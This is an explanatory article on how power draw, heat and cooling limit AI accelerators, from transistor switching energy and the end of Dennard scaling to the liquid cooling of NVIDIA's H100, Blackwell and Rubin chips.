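# How Heat and Power Limits on Processors Constrain Advanced AI Hardware

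## How computing turns electricity into heat

A processor is a chip that does arithmetic and logic by switching tiny electrical circuits on and off. Each switch uses a little electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. A processor's speed is therefore limited by how much power its supply can deliver and how quickly its cooling can remove heat. These limits apply to every computer, including phones, but they matter more for artificial intelligence (AI) than for most software because the largest AI systems use tens of thousands of powerful processors at a time.

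AI software runs on chips, and some engineers conclude from this that heat and electricity now limit what AI can do. The University of Florida's *America's next AI accelerator constraint* (2025), a news release, claims that energy and speed have replaced algorithms and transistor counts as the limits on AI. It adds, "Scaling electronic computing alone is no longer feasible." The release announces an optical method from the university's own laboratories, so the university had a reason to state the claim strongly. The American chip company NVIDIA has since brought a faster electronic chip into full production. But the worry is serious, and judging it requires some physics.

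### From the transistor to the cluster

Processors are built from transistors, which are switches with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current can pass between two others. Nearly all present processors use CMOS, a silicon technology that pairs two types of transistor. One type connects a circuit's output to the supply voltage, and the other connects it to ground, at zero volts. A few transistors make a logic gate, and a few hundred make a simple multiplier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, count 368 in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. A clock signal keeps all the gates in step, and the clock frequency is the number of ticks per second.

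Modern AI consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a processor for that kind of arithmetic, and the most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times per second. A server is a single computer, and one that uses H100s often holds eight of them. Servers sit in cabinets called racks, and a cluster is a set of racks on a fast network, working on the same job. The job may be training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well on its data, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests, and the physics is the same for both.

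The joule is a unit of energy, and the watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses the same energy as one that draws 350 watts for two hours, but the 700-watt chip's cooling system must remove heat twice as fast.

### Where the heat comes from

A processor turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat within the chip. Unlike an electric motor, it produces no motion, and the result of a calculation is a pattern of high and low voltages that holds hardly any energy. A small amount of energy leaves the chip as signals along cables and turns into heat at the other end.

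Most of this heat comes from charging and discharging the wires and transistor inputs. Each one acts as a capacitor, which stores electric charge. A charged capacitor represents a 1, and an empty one represents a 0.

When a gate's output goes from 0 to 1, the power supply charges a capacitance C to the supply voltage V. This takes a charge Q = CV, and because the supply delivers all of it at voltage V, it provides QV = CV² joules. The capacitor stores only ½CV², because its own voltage rises from zero as it charges and averages half of V. The other half of the energy becomes heat in the transistor that carries the current. When the output returns to 0, another transistor connects the capacitor to ground, and the stored energy becomes heat in that transistor. Harvey Mudd College's *Power*, a set of lecture slides on chip design, gives the example of a 1-volt supply and a load of 150 femtofarads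 (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads). In that example, each full cycle turns 150 femtojoules into heat, 75 when the output rises and 75 when it falls.

That result does not depend on electrical resistance. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech show that a transistor that conducts better charges the capacitor faster, with a larger current, but loses the same energy. Ho and colleagues note that present CMOS circuits also lose the half of the energy stored in the capacitor because they discharge it abruptly, and that "adiabatic" or reversible circuits could in principle avoid this loss but would require a substantial redesign.

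The rest is counting. If the output makes a certain number of round trips each second, the heat in watts is CV² times that number, as Pan (2008), in *Design for Low Power*, derives it. Most parts of a chip do not make a round trip at every tick of the clock, so engineers write the number as αf, where f is the clock frequency and α is the activity factor. Summing over the whole chip, and adding the current that leaks through transistors even when they are off, gives the total power:

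P = αCV²f + leakage

The symbol α stands for the share of the chip's capacitance that charges and discharges in one clock tick. The clock wire charges and discharges every tick, so its α is 1. A signal that changes once per tick takes two ticks to do both, so its α is ½. Most signals change far less often, and Ho and colleagues put the typical α for a whole chip at around 10%.

C is the total capacitance, much of which comes from the wires. A modern chip contains kilometres of wiring, and each millimetre has a capacitance of about 200 femtofarads, a value that hardly changes as chips shrink. Charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 0.65 volts dissipates about 85 femtojoules. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of dynamic power, the αCV²f part, to wires, and they think the share has grown since.

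Dynamic power depends on the square of V because a higher voltage puts more charge on each capacitor and also moves that charge through a larger voltage drop. Lowering V by 10% therefore cuts dynamic power by 19%. For decades, chip designers used this by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors, but that stopped working in the mid-2000s.

Doubling the clock frequency f alone doubles both the heat and the work done, so the energy per operation stays the same. But gates switch more slowly at low voltage, so a faster clock usually needs a higher V. If V has to rise in proportion to f, dynamic power grows as the cube of the speed. Lowering both by 20% therefore leaves 80% of the speed for about half the power. Real chips follow the cube only approximately, and below some voltage their transistors stop switching reliably, but the final increments of speed still require the most additional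 power.

Leakage also limits that trick, because it continues for as long as the chip is on, and a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation. The amount of leakage is rather unclear. Ho and colleagues multiply a reported leakage of about 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor by 0.65 volts and 80 billion transistors to get 520 watts, about three quarters of the H100's power rating. The estimate looks much too high for a real H100, but it shows why chip designers can't ignore leakage. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to overtake dynamic power by the end of that decade, but it did not; one 2014 measurement put it below 2% of a processor's energy. *Power Estimation Formula*, a set of University of Cambridge teaching notes, gives 30% for chips running at 1.3 volts. The share varies with the type of transistor, the voltage and the temperature.

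A gate also loses a little energy in the instant when both transistors of a pair conduct at once. In one simple gate, this loss was 20 femtojoules, compared with 100 for charging and discharging.

### A worked example

Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained heat output, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. NVIDIA defines it as a level for planning, not a prediction of the power a given workload will draw. The H100's TDP is up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's specifications.

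Computing is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Any such figure must include the precision, the number of bits that store each number, because a 4-bit multiplication is much less work than a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The University of Tübingen's documentation for its own cluster confirms that the figure without that assumption is half as large, about 989 trillion, or very nearly 10¹⁵.

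Dividing the rate by the power gives the energy efficiency in FLOP per joule:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

The inverse of that figure is about 0.7 picojoules (700 femtojoules) per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same efficiency for the H100. In each clock cycle, the chip performs about 540,000 operations and turns about 0.4 microjoules of electrical energy into heat.

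Little of this energy seems to go into arithmetic. Ho and colleagues give an illustrative figure of roughly 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation by itself. If that is about right for the H100, four fifths of the energy goes to moving data, control circuits, memory and leakage.

NVIDIA's current accelerator, Rubin, does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Its power rating is less certain. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a higher figure of 2,300 watts, citing analysts at the bank KeyBanc. The same article reported faster memory for Rubin, which NVIDIA's datasheet later confirmed, so the higher rating deserves some weight. The table shows both ratings, with Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 generation, in between. The Blackwell Ultra values come from NVIDIA's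 description of the chip, except the 16-bit value, which comes from NVIDIA's figures for a full rack.

| Accelerator | Power (W) | 16-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | – |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹² | 11 × 10¹² |
| Rubin (2026), at 1,800 W | 1,800 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 9.7 × 10¹² | 19 × 10¹² |
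| Rubin (2026), at 2,300 W | 2,300 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 15 × 10¹² |

At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100, mostly because it draws more power; it is only 23% to 57% more efficient. The efficiency gains are larger at low precision, where NVIDIA has concentrated its effort. A 4-bit operation on Rubin takes between a seventh and a fifth of the energy of an 8-bit operation on the H100. Operations on fewer bits need much less circuitry. By a simple rule that Ho and colleagues use, the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about sixteen times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. Lower precision is useful only where a model still works well enough with the coarser numbers.

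Each of these ratios divides a chip's peak speed by its TDP, using datasheet figures. Real programs seldom reach the peak speed, and the chip may draw less than its TDP while running them. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing chips, but they don't predict electricity bills well.

### Heat per chip, power per site, energy per operation

Arguments about AI and energy often treat these as one limit. They have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

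A single chip can shed only so many watts before it overheats. Spreading its circuits over a larger area would make cooling easier, but signals would have further to travel, and at the H100's clock frequency even light in a vacuum covers only 16 centimetres per clock cycle. The heat therefore stays concentrated, and cooling limits how much of it the chip can produce. NVIDIA's maximum power rating rose from 700 watts to 1,200 and then 1,400 before Rubin, whose racks rely entirely on liquid cooling. According to Tom's Hardware, an extra 500 watts would let Rubin hold higher clock frequencies under load and slow down less often. Buyers who reach the power limit of one chip can also add another.

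Adding chips does not help when a site is already using all the electricity it can get. A data centre has a fixed number of megawatts, which must also cover cooling and networking. NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts as the maximum for a Rubin rack, which holds 72 accelerators. That is about 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator, including the rack's other equipment. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run fewer than 32,000 accelerators, even if cooling used no power. Yet NVIDIA quotes 40,000 for a 100-megawatt site. The extra accelerators fit because the operator keeps accelerators below their maximum power and moves unused power between racks as demand shifts. Each chip may run a little slower than its cooling would allow, but the site as a whole does more computing. This only makes sense when the site's power supply is the main limit. NVIDIA describes energy efficiency as a problem for the whole site, not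 just the GPU.

Energy per operation determines how much computing a given amount of electricity can do. At the H100's datasheet efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 7 × 10¹³ joules, or about 20 gigawatt-hours, before any allowance for cooling or for chips running below their peak. A 100-megawatt supply delivers that in about eight days, and a 10-megawatt supply in 82 days. More power for the site or better cooling for the chip shortens the run but does not change the energy it needs. Halving the energy per operation would halve that total and let every chip do twice the work for the same heat. The Landauer limit on erasing information sets a physical minimum on the energy per operation of conventional chips, but present hardware is far above it.

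The Florida release includes all three. The data centres it describes draw megawatts and are limited by the electricity supply to a site, while the aircraft and satellites have trouble getting rid of heat. The optical method it proposes is meant to lower the energy per operation.

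## Why smaller transistors stopped running cooler

For about thirty years, chip designers cut the energy per operation mainly by making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM set out the rules for doing this in a 1974 paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Under these rules, now called Dennard scaling, each generation of chips could hold more transistors and run them faster without giving off more heat per square centimetre. The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s, and much of today's AI hardware design is a response to that.

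### The rules of 1974

Suppose a manufacturer divides the supply voltage and every dimension of a transistor by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The dimensions include the length, the width and the thickness of the insulator under the gate, the terminal that turns the current on and off. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same because it equals voltage divided by distance.

Each transistor now takes up half the area, and its insulator is thinner by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of 1.4. Voltage falls by the same factor, so the charge needed to switch the transistor, which is capacitance times voltage, halves. The current falls only by a factor of 1.4, so it delivers this smaller charge in less time, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster.

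In the formula for dynamic power, αCV²f, the fall in capacitance and the rise in frequency cancel, and the square of the voltage halves. Each transistor therefore gives off half as much heat, but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per unit area stays the same. The energy of each switching event falls by a factor of 2.8.

Real chips followed these rules only loosely. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features on a chip shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. They could do this because they were also replacing an older kind of circuit with CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power. After that, the voltage fell in step with the feature size, down to the 130-nanometre generation. Power density still rose about thirtyfold, so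 chips were already hot when the voltage stopped falling. The main reason for the rise was that designers changed their circuits to double the clock frequency in each generation, instead of increasing it by a factor of 1.4.

### The voltage that could not keep falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Dennard's rules lower this threshold along with the supply voltage, because the switching current depends on the gap between them. With a 1-volt supply and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the gap is 0.7 volts. If the supply drops to 0.5 volts and the threshold stays the same, the gap shrinks to 0.2 volts and the transistor becomes far slower.

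Lowering the threshold has a cost, because a transistor below its threshold still passes a little current. The gate works by raising an energy barrier in the path of the electrons. Heat gives electrons random amounts of energy, so a few always have enough to cross. Their share falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and the yardstick for the barrier is the thermal voltage kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 26 millivolts. Cutting the current tenfold takes at least

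(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 mV

of gate voltage. The size of the transistor appears nowhere in that expression, so shrinking does not help.

At zero gate voltage, a transistor with a threshold of 300 millivolts is five steps of 60 millivolts below its threshold, so at best it leaks a hundred-thousandth of the current it passes at the threshold. Two generations of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold to 150 millivolts, which would multiply each transistor's leakage by about 300, and would fit four times as many transistors in the same area.

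Working chips need more voltage than this for each tenfold drop in leakage, partly because they run warm. At 100°C the minimum is 74 millivolts. At high operating temperatures, a tenfold difference in leakage corresponds to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006).

Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard knew in 1974 that the thermal voltage does not scale, but leakage was then too small to matter. By the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage was a significant part of total power in fast chips. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering the supply and threshold voltages any further would raise the total power needed for a given speed. A lower threshold allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which reduces dynamic power,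 but it also increases leakage. Designers began to optimise the threshold, so the large leakage of fast chips in those years was partly deliberate. Horowitz and colleagues put the best balance at a leakage of about 30% of dynamic power, though anything between 20% and 100% adds less than 10% to the energy used.

The insulator under the gate also could not get much thinner, because electrons tunnel straight through it at a thickness of around a nanometre. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that thinning had ended unless manufacturers could find a better material. Manufacturers did find one, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* credits such materials with reducing leakage. The new materials did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

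If transistor dimensions keep shrinking but the voltage does not, the 1974 calculations soon stop holding. The table shows the change over one generation. The third column is for a chip whose designers also stop raising the clock frequency.

| Change in one generation | Dennard scaling | Constant voltage | Constant voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Supply voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
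| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Dynamic power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
| Heat per area | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Dennard and colleagues likewise found that, at constant voltage, power density rises fourfold over two generations. No cooling system could keep up with that for long. Smaller transistors still used less energy per switching event, even at constant voltage, but this saving was no longer guaranteed to offset the heat from the extra transistors and the faster clock.

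### Stalled clocks and dark silicon

Clock speeds stalled first, and Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* dates the plateau to 2004. Intel's Core i7-965, a desktop processor from 2008, ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second. The H100, from 2022, runs at little more than half that speed.

Transistor counts kept doubling, and manufacturers used the new transistors to add more cores. A core is a processing unit that can run its own stream of instructions, and a chip may hold several or several thousand. But each new core adds heat, and a chip with a fixed power limit may eventually hold more cores than it can run at full speed. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of the chip that has to stay switched off.

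In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) tried to forecast how much dark silicon future chips would have. They started with the speed, power and area of Intel and AMD processors of the 45-nanometre generation. They then scaled these figures to smaller transistors, once using the chip industry's own roadmap and once using a more cautious projection. For each generation, they added cores to a model chip until the cores reached a fixed limit of 111 square millimetres or 125 watts, or until doubling their number made programs less than 10% faster.

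With the roadmap's figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Five generations of doubling should have made chips 32 times faster. The model's average speedup for a standard set of parallel programs was 7.9 times, and only 3.7 times under the cautious projection. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), a later article by the same group, suggested that dark silicon might make further shrinking uneconomic.

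That last warning was wrong, at least for AI chips. The general idea has held up better, since power does limit how fast today's chips can run all their circuits. The percentages are hard to check because the conditions they assumed did not last. They assumed a fixed power budget, which manufacturers got around partly by letting chips draw more power. The H100 can draw up to 700 watts and Blackwell Ultra up to 1,400. The roadmap also implied implausibly fast transistors. By its figures, an ordinary Intel core would have run at 11.78 gigahertz at 8 nanometres, on less than 2 watts. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues reported a consensus that this was unlikely, and used the figures as an optimistic bound.

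Some of the area the model counted as dark was empty because of the software, not heat, since the model stopped adding cores when programs no longer gained from them. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If 1% of a program's work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than 100 times faster, and 64 cores make it only about 39 times faster. In the programs that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used, the share that could run in parallel ranged from 75%, which allows a program to run at most four times faster, to 99.99%.

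GPUs have done much better than the forecast. Constantin estimates that their peak FLOP/s doubles roughly every two years, a 32-fold increase over a decade, and attributes the growth mainly to smaller transistors and more cores. The forecast was therefore a poor guide to the kind of computing that AI needs, though this doesn't refute the underlying model, which assumed constant power and general programs.

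Accelerators have something like dark silicon. The H100 has separate circuits for several number formats, and Ho and colleagues guess that perhaps a third of its transistors, possibly more, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A program that uses only 16-bit numbers leaves some of the other transistors mostly idle. Designers accept this because a circuit built for one format uses less energy than a general one for the same work.

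### Running wide and slow

Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar immediately rejected the forecast that a growing share of cores would have to stay off in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). One alternative is to keep every core on and run them all more slowly.

Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, and that is where the saving comes from. Compare one core at full speed with two cores that each run at half the frequency and 0.8 of the voltage. The two together do as much work per second as the one. Their dynamic power, relative to the single core, is

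2 cores × 0.5 (frequency) × 0.8² (voltage) = 0.64

The pair does the same work for 64% of the power. If the cooling can handle as much heat as the single fast core produced, the designer can add more slow cores until the chip reaches that limit, for about 56% more throughput than the fast core.

Horowitz and colleagues recommended this trade in 2005 and said that the overhead of distributing the work and collecting the results is usually modest. The silicon costs more because the pair needs twice the area, but transistors were still shrinking, which made area plentiful. In effect, designers were using that extra area to make up for the part of Dennard scaling that had failed.

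Dennard and colleagues projected that, between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power. Each would be about 32% faster, giving about 5.3 times the throughput overall. Full Dennard scaling would have given eight times the throughput over the same two generations. The projection assumed that manufacturers could make transistors with much more uniform threshold voltages, which was a large assumption at the time.

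The trade has limits. As the supply voltage approaches the threshold, each further cut slows the transistors more than the last, and small differences between them begin to cause errors, especially in on-chip memory cells. Leakage also reduces the power saving, because two cores have twice as many transistors as one. If leakage made up a fifth of the single core's power, and the leakage current per transistor stayed the same at the lower voltage, the two cores would need 83% of the original power instead of 64%.

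Most of all, the work has to divide into pieces that can run at the same time. A word processor or a web browser has long stretches in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, and a second core barely speeds those up. Multiplying grids of numbers is close to ideal. The product of two 1,000 by 1,000 grids has a million entries, none of which depends on another, so a chip can compute as many at once as it has circuits for.

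This is a large part of why AI moved to parallel accelerators. Graphics chips already had many small, fairly slow cores, because the points of an image are also largely independent of one another. Ordinary software could not make good use of such a design. In the model of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, GPU-like chips became only 2.7 times faster over the five generations, while conventional chips became 7.9 times faster. AI software could use the design well, and it needed the one kind of computing that chips could still improve quickly after 2005. The H100 gets its speed from doing about 540,000 operations in each tick of a fairly slow clock, and a chip that did one operation per tick would need an impossibly high frequency to match it. Heat was not the only cause of the move, since GPUs were also cheap and programmable when AI researchers started using them.

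### FinFETs and the leakage that never took over

A wide, slow chip needs transistors that leak very little. In the flat transistors of the early 2000s, the gate lay on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. Once the channel was a few tens of nanometres long, the voltage at its far end began to lower the energy barrier that the gate was supposed to control. Current then leaked beneath the gate, and reducing it tenfold required changing the gate voltage by well over 60 millivolts.

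The FinFET fixes most of this by changing the transistor's shape. Its channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. This brings the transistor close to the limit of 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold drop in current. Designers can keep the same threshold voltage and get less leakage, or lower the threshold and supply voltages without increasing leakage. FinFETs went into mass production at 22 nanometres, around 2012.

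Ho and colleagues cite figures that put leakage at 0.01% of dynamic power when features were a micrometre across, and at roughly 10% by 100 nanometres. Extrapolating that trend implied that leakage would come to far exceed dynamic power, as the industry's roadmap predicted in the early 2000s.

Leakage was expected to dominate power consumption several years before FinFETs reached the market. Designers probably prevented this at first by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, adopting the new insulators and cutting power to idle parts of the chip. FinFETs, which often get the credit, then kept leakage in check in later generations.

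Sources disagree about how large leakage power is now. Semiconductor Engineering describes it as approaching the same order of magnitude as dynamic power, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 measurement of under 2%. Some of the disagreement must come from comparing different chips, since designers accept leaky transistors for speed but avoid them to extend a phone's battery life. The old forecasts were wrong because they treated leakage as a trend, when designers could largely control it, though with significant trade-offs such as lower speed.

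### Hotter generations to come

Manufacturers are now moving from fins to nanosheets, thin layers of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. After that, they plan to stack the two transistor types of CMOS in a design called the CFET. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, lists the CFET as the leading candidate for the A7 generation, due in 2033. Generation names no longer match any dimension on the chip. A7 nominally means 0.7 nanometres, but its gates will be 42 nanometres apart, the same as in the preceding A10 generation.

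Stacking puts more switching into each square millimetre. In imec simulations reported by TechSpot, power density rises by 12 to 15% between A10 and A5, the generation after A7, and the chip runs about 9°C hotter at the same voltage. Two generations at constant voltage would once have raised power density fourfold. The increase is smaller now mostly because dimensions shrink much less. The extra heat still matters for a chip that is already near its maximum temperature, and a hotter transistor also leaks more current.

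The increase in power density depends heavily on the assumption of equal voltage. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 6 or 7% would cancel the increase. One way to do this is to move the power wires to the back of the chip, where they can be thicker and lose less voltage on the way to the transistors. But this requires manufacturers to grind the silicon very thin, and thin silicon is worse at spreading heat sideways from hot spots. imec (2025) estimates that the thinning could add about 14°C, more than the 9°C that the lower voltage would save.

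## How heat is removed from a chip

An extra 14°C is a lot for a chip that has to stay below about 100°C. If the coolant arrives at 45°C, a temperature difference of only about 55°C is left to drive all of the chip's heat through the layers between it and the coolant.

### From the transistors to the liquid

A chip's transistors sit on one face of a thin piece of silicon called the die. In an AI accelerator, this face points down towards the circuit board, so most of the heat leaves through the back of the die. A metal lid above the die spreads the heat sideways and helps keep the package (the assembly of dies and memory) from bending. A cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through fine channels, sits on top of the lid.

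Two hard surfaces pressed together touch at only a few points, and the air trapped between them conducts heat poorly. Manufacturers therefore fill the gaps with a soft thermal interface material (TIM), such as a gel or an easily melted metal. Engineers call the layer between the die and the lid TIM1, and the layer between the lid and the cold plate TIM2. *Key Thermal Advances Driving Next-Gen AI Chip Design in 2026*, an article by Siemens, which sells thermal design software, lists both layers among the most persistent obstacles to cooling a chip.

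Heat flows through a layer only if one side is hotter than the other. The thermal resistance of the layer is the temperature difference it needs for each watt, and the resistances of successive layers add up. This gives the basic formula of chip cooling, which Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, use to simulate whole buildings:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

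Take a 1,000-watt chip with coolant at 45°C. For the limit, van Erp, Fahrni and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Chip-cooling using Embedded Biomimetic Microfluidics*, give 100°C for computing dies (the memory stacked beside them has to stay below 85°C). The whole path can then have a resistance of at most

(100°C − 45°C) ÷ 1,000 W = 0.055°C per watt

With a resistance of 0.04, the chip would run at 85°C. With 0.06, it would reach 105°C and have to slow down. The resistance can be higher if the coolant is colder, and 0.08 would be enough with coolant at 20°C. It must be lower if the chip uses more power, and a 2,300-watt chip with 45°C coolant needs 0.024.

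Part of that resistance comes from the coolant warming as it absorbs heat. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an NVIDIA blog post, Parker (2026) describes liquid that enters at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The hottest part of the chip may sit near the outlet, so a careful designer would allow for a temperature rise of only 45°C across the solid layers. A faster flow would reduce the coolant's warming but require more pumping power.

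The joints and the lid use up much of the rest. For an Intel i9 desktop processor, van Erp and colleagues put the combined thermal resistance of the lid and the two joints, TIM1 and TIM2, at 0.17°C per watt, and that of the complete path with a cold plate at 0.32 to 0.46. Even a perfect cold plate would not reduce the 0.17. These values are higher than an accelerator's because the i9's die is only about a ninth of the size.

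### Heat flux and hot spots

A layer's thermal resistance is its thickness divided by the product of its area and thermal conductivity. The temperature difference across the layer therefore depends on the heat flux, which is power divided by area. Two chips with the same TDP can need very different cooling if one has twice the silicon area.

Silicon conducts heat fairly well. At 100 W/cm², a die 0.8 millimetres thick is about 5°C hotter at the transistors than at its back. At 500 W/cm² the difference would be 27°C, or less in a small hot spot, where some of the heat would escape sideways. Every joint above the die adds another temperature difference, which also rises in proportion to the heat flux.

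Real chips have such hot spots because some circuits are busier than others. Van Erp and colleagues estimate that in an Intel i7 running at 5 gigahertz, the six cores produce 190 of the chip's 210 watts, and power is uneven even within a core. They also re-examined an earlier experiment on this model of chip, in which coolant flowed past tiny pins cut into the silicon. The thermal resistance was 0.20°C per watt based on the average core temperature but 0.45 based on the hottest core, so the chip could handle less than half the power calculated from the average. In their simulation of a similar design, the coolant warmed as it crossed the chip and left the cores near the outlet hotter, which probably explains the difference.

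A chip can therefore reach its temperature limit while most of its area is still cool. I-Connect007, a trade publication, adds that hot spots in AI accelerators move as work shifts between circuits, so a cooler designed for one fixed pattern of hot spots will sometimes cool the wrong places.

### Leakage, runaway and throttling

A hotter chip also produces more heat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*, leakage roughly doubles for every 10°C increase, which comes to about 7% per degree.

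Suppose the 1,000-watt chip above has a thermal resistance of 0.055°C per watt and 100 of its watts are leakage. One more watt of switching power warms it by 0.055°C, which adds 0.38 watts of leakage. That leakage warms the chip further and adds another 0.14 watts, and so on. In total, each extra watt of useful switching power raises the chip's heat output by about 1.6 watts.

If leakage were 260 watts instead, each round would add as much heat as the one before, and the temperature would keep climbing, which engineers call thermal runaway. Lower thermal resistance raises the threshold because each watt then warms the chip less. This is one reason good cooling helps even when a chip is well below its maximum temperature.

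When a temperature sensor reaches its limit, a chip's control circuits lower the clock frequency and usually the voltage, long before the heat would destroy the chip. This is called thermal throttling. Dynamic power falls much faster than speed, so a modest slowdown greatly reduces the heat produced.

Van Erp and colleagues raised the i7's clock speed under a heavy test load until one core began to throttle. Throttling began at 4.7 gigahertz and 160 watts with an air cooler, and at 5.0 gigahertz and 250 watts with a cold plate. The cold plate removed 56% more heat but allowed only a 6% higher clock speed. The chip was running beyond its normal settings, where extra speed requires the most additional power, but accelerators also gain proportionally less speed than they add in heat, though the gap is smaller.

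Throttling is a bigger problem in a cluster than these percentages suggest, because accelerators that train one model together have to exchange results frequently, and a single slow chip can delay the others.

### Air against water

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 12 kilojoules of heat when it warms by 10°C. The same volume of water absorbs about 42,000 kilojoules, or 3,500 times as much. Removing 1 kilowatt of heat with that temperature rise therefore takes about 5 cubic metres of air a minute, or 1.4 litres of water a minute.

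For a 227-kilowatt Rubin rack, the same calculation gives more than 1,100 cubic metres of air a minute, or about 325 litres of water.

Air also absorbs heat poorly from a solid surface, so an air-cooled chip needs a tall heat sink with many fins. Van Erp and colleagues write that taller heat sinks push accelerators further apart, which slows the signals between them. They add that fans can use up to a quarter of the power of a thin server with ordinary processors, though the share is lower for GPU servers.

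*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared liquid and air cooling on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Both used the same supply of 20°C chilled water, which cooled the chips through cold plates in one server and cooled only the air leaving the rack in the other. The liquid-cooled GPUs ran at 41 to 50°C and the air-cooled ones at 54 to 72°C. In training runs, the liquid-cooled server drew 1 to 1.5 kilowatts less, partly because it had four fans instead of eight.

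In a two-hour stress test, the liquid-cooled GPUs also achieved 17% more FLOP/s than the air-cooled ones. I expect overheating explains little of this difference, because the air-cooled chips were far below 100°C.

Leakage may account for part of it, because a cooler chip leaks less and can use more of a fixed power limit for computing. But the comparison used only one server of each kind, so differences between individual chips could also have contributed. The lead author works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment, although the other authors are at universities and national laboratories.

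The test also shows that air can still cool a 700-watt chip. Van Erp and colleagues associate liquid cooling with chips above 750 watts, and I-Connect007 puts the practical limit of air at around 1,000 watts. Cost and space set this limit, so it depends on how tightly the operator packs the chips. Ko and colleagues put a traditional air-cooled rack at 7 to 10 kilowatts and AI racks at 30 to more than 100. Parker quotes the head of Motivair as saying that liquid became "mandatory" above a certain wattage per chip. Motivair sells liquid cooling and so has an interest in saying this, but NVIDIA's designs support the claim.

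### Power by generation

The next table lists NVIDIA's accelerators from the H100 onwards. The heat flux is an average, calculated by dividing TDP by the area of the computing dies, which is 8.1 cm² for the H100 and about 16 cm² for its successors. This somewhat overestimates the flux because the memory in the package produces part of the heat.

| Accelerator | TDP (W) | Status of the TDP | Average heat flux (W/cm²) |
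|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | official | 86 |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 (2024) | 1,200 | official | 75 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 | official | 88 |
| Rubin (2026), efficient setting | 1,800 | official, as an assumption in a datasheet | 113 |
| Rubin (2026), full power | 2,300 | reported | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra (planned for 2027) | none published | only rack power projected | – |

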